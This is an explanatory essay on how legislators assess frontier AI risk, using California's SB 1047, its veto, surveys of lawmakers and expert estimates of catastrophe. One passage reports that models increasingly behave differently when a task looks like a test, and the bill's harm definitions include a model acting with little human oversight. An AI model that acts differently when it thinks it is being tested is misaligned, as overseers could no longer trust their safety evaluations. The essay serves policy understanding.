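# Can legislators assess the risks of frontier AI, and why does uncertainty lead to vetoes?

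## What do legislators have to judge when they vote on a frontier AI bill?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model may draft contracts, write software and answer graduate-level chemistry questions. Few companies can afford to build one from scratch, since a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Supporters of a bill fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or do great damage itself while acting with little human supervision. Opponents worry that a law written now would burden a useful technology because of dangers that may never arise. Legislators cannot measure the danger, and the experts they hear disagree about it.

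California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best-known example of a frontier AI bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its drafters had to turn vague fears into definitions that a court could apply, and those definitions illustrate what legislators have to decide.

### Which models, and which harms

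A bill that regulates "powerful AI" has to define which models it covers. Most drafters use a compute threshold, a number of training calculations above which a model falls under the law. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal parameters, called weights, until the outputs improve. The developer can count the calculations this takes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by twenty-six zeros) and also required that the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also covered anyone who trained a covered model further ("fine-tuning") if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

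A developer can estimate such numbers before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what it does. But they measure the effort that goes into a model rather than the danger it poses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, points out that developers increasingly improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers. A count of training operations leaves out that computation. To deal with part of this problem, SB 1047 would have required a state agency to reset the compute figures every year from 2027, although the $100 million floor would have stayed, adjusted for inflation.

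The second definition concerns the harm. Catastrophic risk is the chance of a single event with mass casualties or very large damage, and each statute sets its own figures. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm". It covered:

- the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
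- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The definitions set no number for "mass casualties". They excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so legislators have to judge marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it. The exclusion is fair to developers, but it makes the factual question harder. To judge the marginal risk for a particular weapon, a legislator has to know what an attacker could do using a search engine and a library, and how much more the attacker could do with the model.

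"Catastrophic risk" is also a slightly misleading name. In decision theory, "risk" means the probabilities are known, while "uncertainty" means they are unknown or disputed. Insurers of airliners deal mostly with risk because they have decades of flights and accidents to count, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes three earlier cases in which scientists raised the possibility that research itself could cause a disaster: the first recombinant DNA experiments, work to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few experts thought might conceivably destroy the Earth. In each case, competent people disagreed over whether the danger deserved serious attention at all, and comparisons with better-known processes gave at best a very weak upper limit on its probability.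 According to the article, whether those probabilities were tiny or unknowable depends on one's philosophy of probability, and in particular on how far one is a Bayesian, someone who treats probability as a degree of belief and will put a number on nearly anything. When a witness tells a committee that the chance of an AI disaster is 10 per cent, the figure is a degree of belief, which may be well informed but isn't based on how often such disasters have happened.

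### Doubts about the technology, doubts about the law

A legislator can be unsure how likely the harm from frontier AI is, how large it would be, and how soon it would come. Separately, the legislator can be unsure whether the law would work, what it would cost, and whether anyone could undo it if it turned out badly.

The evidence about the technology's risks is uneven. Bengio and colleagues regard harm from AI-generated media and from cyberattacks as well documented, while the case for dangers from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The evidence on biological weapons falls in between. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These inconclusive results are a reason for concern, but they do not establish that the models are dangerous,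 and they leave open how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds an attacker back.

The tests also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Models have become more likely to behave differently when a task looks like a test. A system may also still have faults when a "red team", a group that attacks it to find them, finds none, especially if the team had little time or access. The timing is uncertain too. In the same assessment, Bengio and colleagues treat a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration before 2030 as all plausible.

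Doubts about the law get less public attention but are just as serious. Companies, auditors and regulators have many risk-management practices, from incident reports to staged releases, but there is little evidence of how well these work outside the laboratory, partly because few people report incidents or monitor the results. Some of the missing evidence would emerge only if reporting were required. There is also no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A legislator who votes to make such practices compulsory is therefore requiring methods with a short record.

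Legislators also have to judge whether a bill would put their own country's AI developers at a disadvantage. Governments that see AI as economically and strategically important may hesitate to slow those developers if rivals do nothing similar. Legislators must consider timing too, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A bill may therefore describe outdated technology by the time it becomes binding.

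A legislator can have one of these doubts without the other. One member may think the danger is grave but that the bill would do nothing to reduce it, while another may think the danger is far-fetched but still support the bill because it would impose little burden. The objection "we don't know enough" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says what we don't know enough about. Uncertainty about the technology does not by itself count for or against a law, but uncertainty about what the law would do bears directly on the vote.

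### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The standard account of what goes wrong when legislators wait for more evidence comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who wrote mainly about cases such as nuclear power, pollution and the motor car. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his 1980 statement of the problem. He argued that while a technology is young, society can still control it, but too little is known about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

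It is hard to predict a technology's effects early on because they depend on how people use it, and people have not started using it yet. Later, the technology is hard to control because firms have invested in it, customers have changed their habits, and a constituency has formed with an interest in keeping it. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct, rather than give up on control.

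Regulators have managed some technological dangers well, which the dilemma, taken literally, would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* sorts these successes by how much regulators knew and, separately, how much they could control. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A novel engine still emits familiar pollutants, so regulators know what to limit and can catch up after the cars are on the road. Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation knew little about rare, severe accidents, but succeeded because they had strong control. The danger was confined to a limited number of facilities or standardised machines, competent organisations ran them, engineers could build in many layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

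Frontier AI doesn't fit either pattern well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that catching up later works only if nature can tolerate the damage and the harm isn't a sudden or irreversible collapse, as a catastrophe would be. Nuclear power is a better comparison, since few companies can afford to train a leading model and regulators can identify them. But a reactor stays in one place, while a model's weights can be copied by anyone and recalled by nobody once a developer publishes them. The chance to control a model may therefore end in a single day, without the gradual entrenchment of interests that Collingridge described. There is also no agreement on strict control of frontier AI.

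A further difficulty is that the name "artificial intelligence" covers many activities with very different dangers. The article, written before today's language models, already grouped AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as "weakly defined" technologies for this reason. Laws aimed at such a broad category tend to restrict harmless activities and miss harmful ones, and people can evade them with small technical changes. A compute threshold is best understood as an attempt to avoid these problems by regulating a short list of identifiable models instead of "AI", though the models it covers may not be the right ones.

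Policymakers now more often encounter this problem as the "evidence dilemma", the name Bengio and colleagues give it. According to the 2026 edition of their report, a government that acts too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", while one that waits for firm proof may leave people unprotected against serious harm. The dilemma arises because capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to collect and hard to interpret. The report does not favor either course because its mandate excludes policy recommendations.

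The two dilemmas overlap. Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to change, and the word "entrenching" in the newer dilemma extends that worry to laws. A statute creates auditors, compliance departments and officials whose work depends on it, so a legislature that finds it useless five years later may struggle to repeal it.

### Two ways of being wrong

Put the danger on one side and the vote on the other, and there are four outcomes, two of which are mistakes.

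| | The danger proves small or remote | The danger proves grave |
|---|---|---|
| **The bill becomes law** | A needless law: developers bear the cost, some useful work slows or stops, and nobody is much safer | The law prevents or limits harm, provided it works |
| **The bill fails** | Nothing lost | A missing law: people suffer harm that a law might have prevented |

If frontier AI is dangerous, a bad law can be worse than it appears in the upper right-hand box, because people may trust it to protect them and become less careful.

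The table also shows why appeals to caution settle so little in this debate. A legislator may vote for a bill out of caution, because the technology might be dangerous and she doesn't want to leave a needed law unpassed, while a governor may veto the same bill out of caution, because its effects are unproven and he doesn't want a needless law. Recommending "a cautious approach" to AI is therefore uninformative unless it is clear whether the caution is about the technology or the law.

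The precautionary principle turns the first kind of caution into a rule. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible harm. The best-known formulation is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations environment conference of 1992. That version covers only "cost-effective measures", so a government that follows it must still ask what a measure costs and whether it works. Critics usually attack a much stronger version, under which nobody may introduce a technology until its developers have proved it harmless. Few technologies could pass that test, and a legislator can reject it and still accept the Rio wording.

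Legislators also have to judge how strong the evidence of harm must be to justify a law. No standard is neutral, because requiring stronger evidence makes them less likely to pass needless laws but more likely to fail to pass needed ones. The sensible standard also depends on what the law would do, since a duty to publish a document needs less evidence than a ban.

### What SB 1047 would have required

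SB 1047 contained both sorts of duty. Most of it was process regulation, meaning rules about how developers work. Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not those that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

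Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. Each year after that, it had to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer and, from 2026, undergo an independent audit. It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and it could not retaliate against employees who reported dangers.

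One provision was substantive regulation, meaning a rule about what developers may build or release. It barred developers from making a covered model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The Attorney General could enforce the duties by suing for damages and court orders, and could seek civil penalties if a violation caused death, injury or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the caps would be about $10 million and $30 million.

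SB 1047 did not state how probable a catastrophe was. It required developers to take "reasonable care" and listed what would count in judging whether they had, including how their protocols compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. The job of estimating the danger passed from the legislature to the company, then to an auditor, and perhaps eventually to a court. A member could therefore vote for the bill without thinking a catastrophe likely, but had to believe that a developer using the tests of the day could tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. The evaluation gap weakens the bill's design most by undermining this assumption.

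The bill's text also changed while members were considering it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, covered a March draft. The Senate passed a version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In August, after advice from industry, Wiener dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and softened the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9.

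### One signature

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047's support in the August votes exceeded that threshold in the Senate but fell six votes short in the Assembly.

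Uncertainty did not stop legislators from passing SB 1047. They had the same thin evidence as the governor, and the final text passed by comfortable majorities in both chambers, with 78 members in favour and 25 against in total. The governor alone decided to veto it. Lawmakers had until 30 November 2024 to override the veto. The last action listed on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page is the Senate's 29 September entry, "Consideration of Governor's veto pending."

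## How much do legislators understand about AI, and who advises them?

The 103 California legislators who voted on the final text of SB 1047 needed to know which claims about frontier models had good evidence behind them, and what the bill would change. For example, to judge the claim that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, a member has to ask who ran the test, whether it compared the model with a search engine, and whether the company already does what the bill would require. Members can ask these questions without a computer science degree or knowing how to train a language model, but they need somebody who can find the answers.

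Legislatures have handled other technical subjects by setting a standard and leaving specialists at an agency to apply it, so legislators can vote sensibly without being experts themselves. Since 1962, US law has required a drug's maker to show substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. Physicians and statisticians at the Food and Drug Administration apply that standard to each new drug. For nuclear power, Congress required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work out what that means for a given reactor.

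The arrangement depends on specialists who have reliable tests and the power to demand data. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the drug trial, and in most places no equivalent of the drug regulator. Senator Wiener cut the specialist office, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047, so members needed good advice even more before they voted.

### What the surveys found

Surveys of lawmakers mostly ask for opinions about AI and seldom test knowledge. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff provide a baseline in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, but only 129 offices, in 44 states, took part. Of these, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They agreed less on what to do. Only 45 per cent supported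 a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, though this was the second most popular proposal, after privacy legislation. Two-thirds of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight.

With a response rate of 2 per cent, the survey probably over-represents offices that already cared about the subject. It also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so respondents were more likely to be thinking of hiring software or facial recognition than of a model that might help build a weapon.

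Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 used AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Thirty-eight per cent were undecided on whether government should use AI more. Among Democrats, 73 per cent wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7 per cent wanted the states to do it. Among Republicans, 40 per cent wanted the states to regulate it, 28 per cent wanted the federal government to, and 8 per cent wanted no regulation. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case two Republicans opposed all regulation.

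A month later, Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that six in ten policymakers used AI at least once a day. The most common purpose, cited by 42 per cent, was background research on policies and issues. Thirty per cent of Republicans and 23 per cent of Democrats found it helpful in shaping their perspectives. Lawmakers thus get some of their advice from chatbots, and a member who asks one about a frontier AI bill is consulting a product whose maker the bill might regulate. The answer may be good, but the member should check it against another source.

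None of these percentages measures understanding. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know how its developer tests for dangerous capabilities, and an undecided member may have thought harder than a decided one. But the surveys are evidence against the idea that legislators are indifferent to AI or broadly hostile to regulating it.

### Advisers inside the legislature

For two decades the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to evaluate technical claims. Congress created it in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Its staff worked with outside panels that included people with a stake in the subject, and a full assessment often took more than a year. Its reports described what the evidence supported and laid out options for Congress, usually without recommending one. In 1983, for example, the office reviewed the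 research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them this way.

Congress closed the office in 1995. Republicans had won both chambers the year before after promising to shrink government, and they began with Congress's own spending. The office cost roughly $20 million a year and had few defenders outside the committees it served. Critics said its reports came too late for votes and duplicated work available elsewhere. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since the 1980s, when it published doubts about President Reagan's missile-defence plan. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so a later Congress could revive it by restoring the funding.

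Other bodies do parts of the same work. The Government Accountability Office, best known for auditing federal programmes, began technology assessment in 2002 and formed a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings, mostly from existing research. The National Academies, a private institution, convene expert committees when Congress or an agency commissions a study. Fellowships also place scientists in congressional offices. A fellow can read a developer's safety report the night before a hearing, which an assessment office can't do, but a fellow serves only one office and usually leaves after a year.

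State legislators generally have less help, and many of them serve part time. California's legislators have more help than those in most states. They work full time, and the California Council on Science and Technology places scientists and engineers in their offices. Professional committee consultants analyze each bill, and they wrote the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047.

Central research staff in other states often do a different job. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026) counts 15 state bills on AI and health in 2023 and 168 in 2025. Members can learn from a memo like this what other states are trying, but they need other research to find out whether a particular medical AI system is safe or whether another state's rule reduced any harm.

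The volume of bills also limits how closely anyone can study one of them. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, and the largest group, 223 bills, dealt with government's own use of AI. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* describes a common strategy in which states govern their own use of AI first, then regulate where harms are easy to see and rules are easy to enforce. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce expertise, but it makes frontier AI bills among the last to get attention, because the harms they address are the hardest to see.

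### Witnesses and lobbyists

Committee hearings bring in outside knowledge, but who testifies depends heavily on who has a reason to turn up. Jacobson and her co-authors compared two AI bills in Colorado. The first, in 2021, covered insurers' use of algorithms. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The second, in 2022, restricted facial recognition. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill.

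Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped to keep the second debate from splitting along party lines. That is plausible, but the bills also differed in subject and in who would bear the cost, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Their survey gives the suggestion some support. Asked whom to listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social implications, both parties ranked academics second on average.

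Lobbyists inform legislators as well as pressure them. A company's lawyer may be the only person at a meeting who knows how much it would cost to comply with a clause, and Wiener took advice from industry when he amended SB 1047. Accurate advice can still mislead, because the company chooses which facts to share. Legislators normally correct for this by hearing from the other side.

### What developers know, and what nobody knows

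Hearing from opposing witnesses helps legislators less with frontier AI because the companies hold so much of the evidence. A developer knows what data it used, which dangerous-capability tests it ran, how the model behaved before the company added safeguards, and what users have since tried to do with it. Outside researchers usually have only the finished product and whatever the company has chosen to publish, so an independent academic witness may know less about the model than a junior engineer at the company.

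Drug regulators faced a similar information gap and narrowed it by requiring companies to submit trial data before selling a drug. Disclosure requirements and audits for AI would address the same part of the problem.

They would leave another part untouched, because developers do not fully understand their own models. Engineers write the training procedure, but the model gets its abilities by adjusting a vast number of weights during training, and nobody can read those weights the way a programmer reads code. In 2022, for example, researchers at Google found that large language models solved many more school mathematics problems, without further training, when the prompt included examples worked out step by step. A company can therefore testify in good faith that its model lacks some ability and turn out to be wrong, which is one reason for the evaluation gap.

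A committee questioning a developer has to work out whether the information it wants exists. Members can request or subpoena test results that the company hasn't published. But if nobody has run the test, or nobody knows how to design a good one, the legislature has to pay for research or decide without it.

### Does information change lawmakers' minds?

Advice can improve a vote only if lawmakers respond to it. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving information to randomly chosen officials and not to others. The results are more encouraging than the common view that politicians ignore experts.

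Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates. Officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether it suited Republicans or Democrats better. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) re-ran Lee's published code in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and reproduced his results almost perfectly. This checked his analysis but did not repeat the experiment with new officials.

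In a later experiment, which the researchers describe in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, 232 elected local officials each received either strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and stand-your-ground laws. The strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it.

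Officials may tell a researcher one thing and do another, so evidence about their actions is worth more. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors, 881 of whom were randomly chosen and invited to a 45-minute session on research into tax reminder letters. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the control group were sending the letters, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. The policy was cheap, though, and mayors could adopt it largely on their own, whereas a frontier AI bill needs majorities in two chambers and a governor's signature.

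Experiments inside American state legislatures come closer to that situation. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned legislators to receive research on pending proposals. Briefings of this kind made members more likely to co-sponsor the bills concerned, according to Grossmann's interview with him in *When policymakers follow informed expertise*. Zelizer also randomised which bills a bipartisan caucus discussed. Discussion brought in more co-sponsors from both parties but did not affect whether the bills passed. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, repeated that analysis in several ways and confirmed the main results. Information can therefore persuade individual members without changing which bills pass.

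In a field experiment on AI policy, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others described only the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the message stressed technological competition or ethics. They measured engagement by counting clicks on further resources, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Stories engaged legislators just as well as expert information did. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) calls the stories equally "persuasive", but the experiment measured interest and did not test whether anyone changed position. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that technical reports will win legislators' attention on merit.

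### Do they notice how uncertain the evidence is?

Advisers on frontier AI have to convey both an estimate and how uncertain it is. Officials seem to be worse at understanding the uncertainty.

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, surveyed 1,713 American local officials in November 2025, nearly all of them employees (2.5 per cent held elected office). Each official saw tables comparing two invented programmes in housing, criminal justice or staff wellbeing, with up to 15 facts about each, and said which, if either, they would recommend. The researchers varied the facts at random to see what each was worth:

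| Change in the description of the programme | Rise in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

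Officials gave the results of a focus group almost as much weight as those of a randomised experiment, although a focus group can't reliably measure how well a programme works. They also rated the research behind a programme as more trustworthy when the reported effect was large, even though nothing else differed. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

That seems to contradict the experiment in which strong evidence worked and weak evidence didn't, but the difference is probably in how the evidence was presented. The 232 elected officials read a message whose whole case was either several large studies or a single anecdote, while in the tables the method was one row among many. If presentation does explain the difference, a witness who wants legislators to notice that evidence is weak should say so plainly rather than leave them to infer it from the sample size.

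Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's reactions to new evidence with a mathematical standard. They recruited 400 people, mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid and development agencies. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to poor families whose children attend school. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and assigned probabilities again. Some saw better results than they had expected and some saw worse ones, with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals (the range of effects compatible with the data).

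The standard was Bayes' rule for revising a belief. In the simple case where beliefs and results both follow a bell curve, it gives:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Variance measures the spread, and so the uncertainty, of each estimate. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If the official and the study are equally uncertain, *k*, the weight on the study, is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is nine times the official's, *k* falls to one tenth and the estimate should rise only to 2.2.

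Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. They also seemed to react too little to the width of the confidence interval, although this result was noisy and statistically significant in only one of the three main regressions. Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of these two tendencies on a typical participant who read six studies. That person would believe the programme was about 9 per cent more effective than Bayes' rule implies, and the range in which they expected the true effect to lie would be 31 per cent too narrow.

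Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers had higher initial expectations than researchers and were surer of them, despite knowing the programmes less well. But the study found no significant difference in how the two groups revised their beliefs, so replacing politicians with scientists would not obviously solve the problem. The bias towards good news is also not firmly established. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, though they too calculated that officials gave less weight to sample size than Bayes' rule would suggest.

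Neglecting uncertainty could lead legislators to vote for or against a bill on frontier AI. One member may hear that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and forget how little evidence supports that figure, while another may put too much trust in a forecast of the bill's cost. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments concerned programmes with measurable effects, not a disaster that has never happened.

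Better presentation seems to help. Vivalt and Coville's participants followed Bayes' rule more closely when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked officials what various government programmes were worth. OES (the federal government's Office of Evaluation Sciences) describes the sample as 191 federal employees from 22 agencies. When a programme had 10 per cent more impact, they valued it only about 3.3 per cent more. With decision aids, such as a side-by-side comparison of programmes, the figure rose to about 5.3 per cent. A legislative office could produce a similar comparison of a few competing AI bills at little cost.

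### If they don't understand it, should they leave it alone?

Critics often argue that lawmakers who do not understand AI should not legislate on it. This caution about making law has some merit. A statute compels people to act and its mistakes can be hard to undo, so lawmakers who can't foresee a rule's effects have a reason not to impose it.

But the argument applies to far more votes than the people who make it usually intend. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a federal standard that would pre-empt, or override, state AI rules. Two earlier legislative attempts at pre-emption had failed (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A member of Congress who votes for such a standard has to judge what the state laws do, what they cost developers, and which harms might follow without them. State legislators face the same questions when they vote for the rules. Members also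 need to know whether an AI law has been working to repeal it responsibly, and they need some idea of what the money will produce to subsidise AI. SB 1047 included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and a member who knew too little to judge the bill's safety rules was little better placed to judge the cluster.

Applied consistently, then, the argument would block any change to the law. Some opponents of regulation would reply that restrictions need a justification and freedom does not. That is a respectable view about the burden of proof, but it doesn't depend on how much legislators know about AI, and it doesn't support a subsidy.

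Someone still has to judge the risks when a legislature does nothing. If a model causes serious harm and no statute applies, a judge or jury may have to decide afterwards whether the developer took reasonable care, probably with less technical support than a legislative committee can get. Until then, the companies decide what is safe to release. They know much more about their models than legislators or courts do, but they also profit from releasing them.

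Legislators' limited understanding of AI can help determine what a law should contain. A legislator who can't tell which test best detects a dangerous capability shouldn't write a particular test into a statute, but can still set the goal, give a specialist body the power to choose and update the tests, and fix a date to review the results. SB 1047 delegated the compute threshold in this way, but it created no agency like the Food and Drug Administration to decide, before a model's release, the harder question of how much risk is unreasonable.

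## How can a legislator act when experts disagree about catastrophe?

A legislator who asks AI experts how likely a catastrophe is will often hear "10 per cent", but the experts use that number for different events. Evan Hubinger, who works at the developer Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent over the same period was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

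In a survey published in September 2026, AI researchers gave a median probability of 10 per cent that AI would ever cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel about a different event, a disaster directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The panel's median was also 10 per cent if AI progress before 2030 is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow.

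### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected responses to its latest survey in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five major AI conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

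The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 round. Across three versions of the question, 1,489 people gave a mean of about 18 per cent and a median of 10. Twenty-six per cent put the chance at 25 per cent or more. At the other end, a quarter put it at 1 per cent or less, according to the quartiles that Hanania gives in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

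The median had doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier, but worry probably grew by less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but their estimates still varied enormously.

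| Who answered | Event | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 1% to 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | about 0% to 1% |

The two groups agree much more about smaller disasters. FRI now runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters, introduced in Murphy and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.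 The public's figure was 35 per cent.

For a legislator, the second kind of question is often more relevant. SB 1047 would have applied to mass casualties or to cyberattacks costing $500 million, which are far short of extinction. A member could think such an event likely enough to prepare for without deciding whether Hinton was right about the end of humanity. The panel's figure can't be applied directly to the bill, though, because it also includes accidents with military systems, errors in infrastructure and other harms the bill might not have covered.

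*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming answers from another panel. Its 272 experts, consulted over three rounds in late 2025, judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years under business as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. FRI's experts gave only 62 per cent to a less deadly event over a period five times as long. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the total, and people who rate a long list of dangers one at a time may also give each a higher probability than they would if they had to make the figures consistent.

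### Objections to the surveys

The AI Impacts sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the group drew names from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the group published them.

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to the charge that worried people are more likely to take part. Her team hid the topic in the invitation, wrote to every author it could reach, paid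 participants and sent many reminders. These precautions are sensible, but hiding the topic in the invitation can't stop people from dropping out once they read the questions, as Dietterich did.

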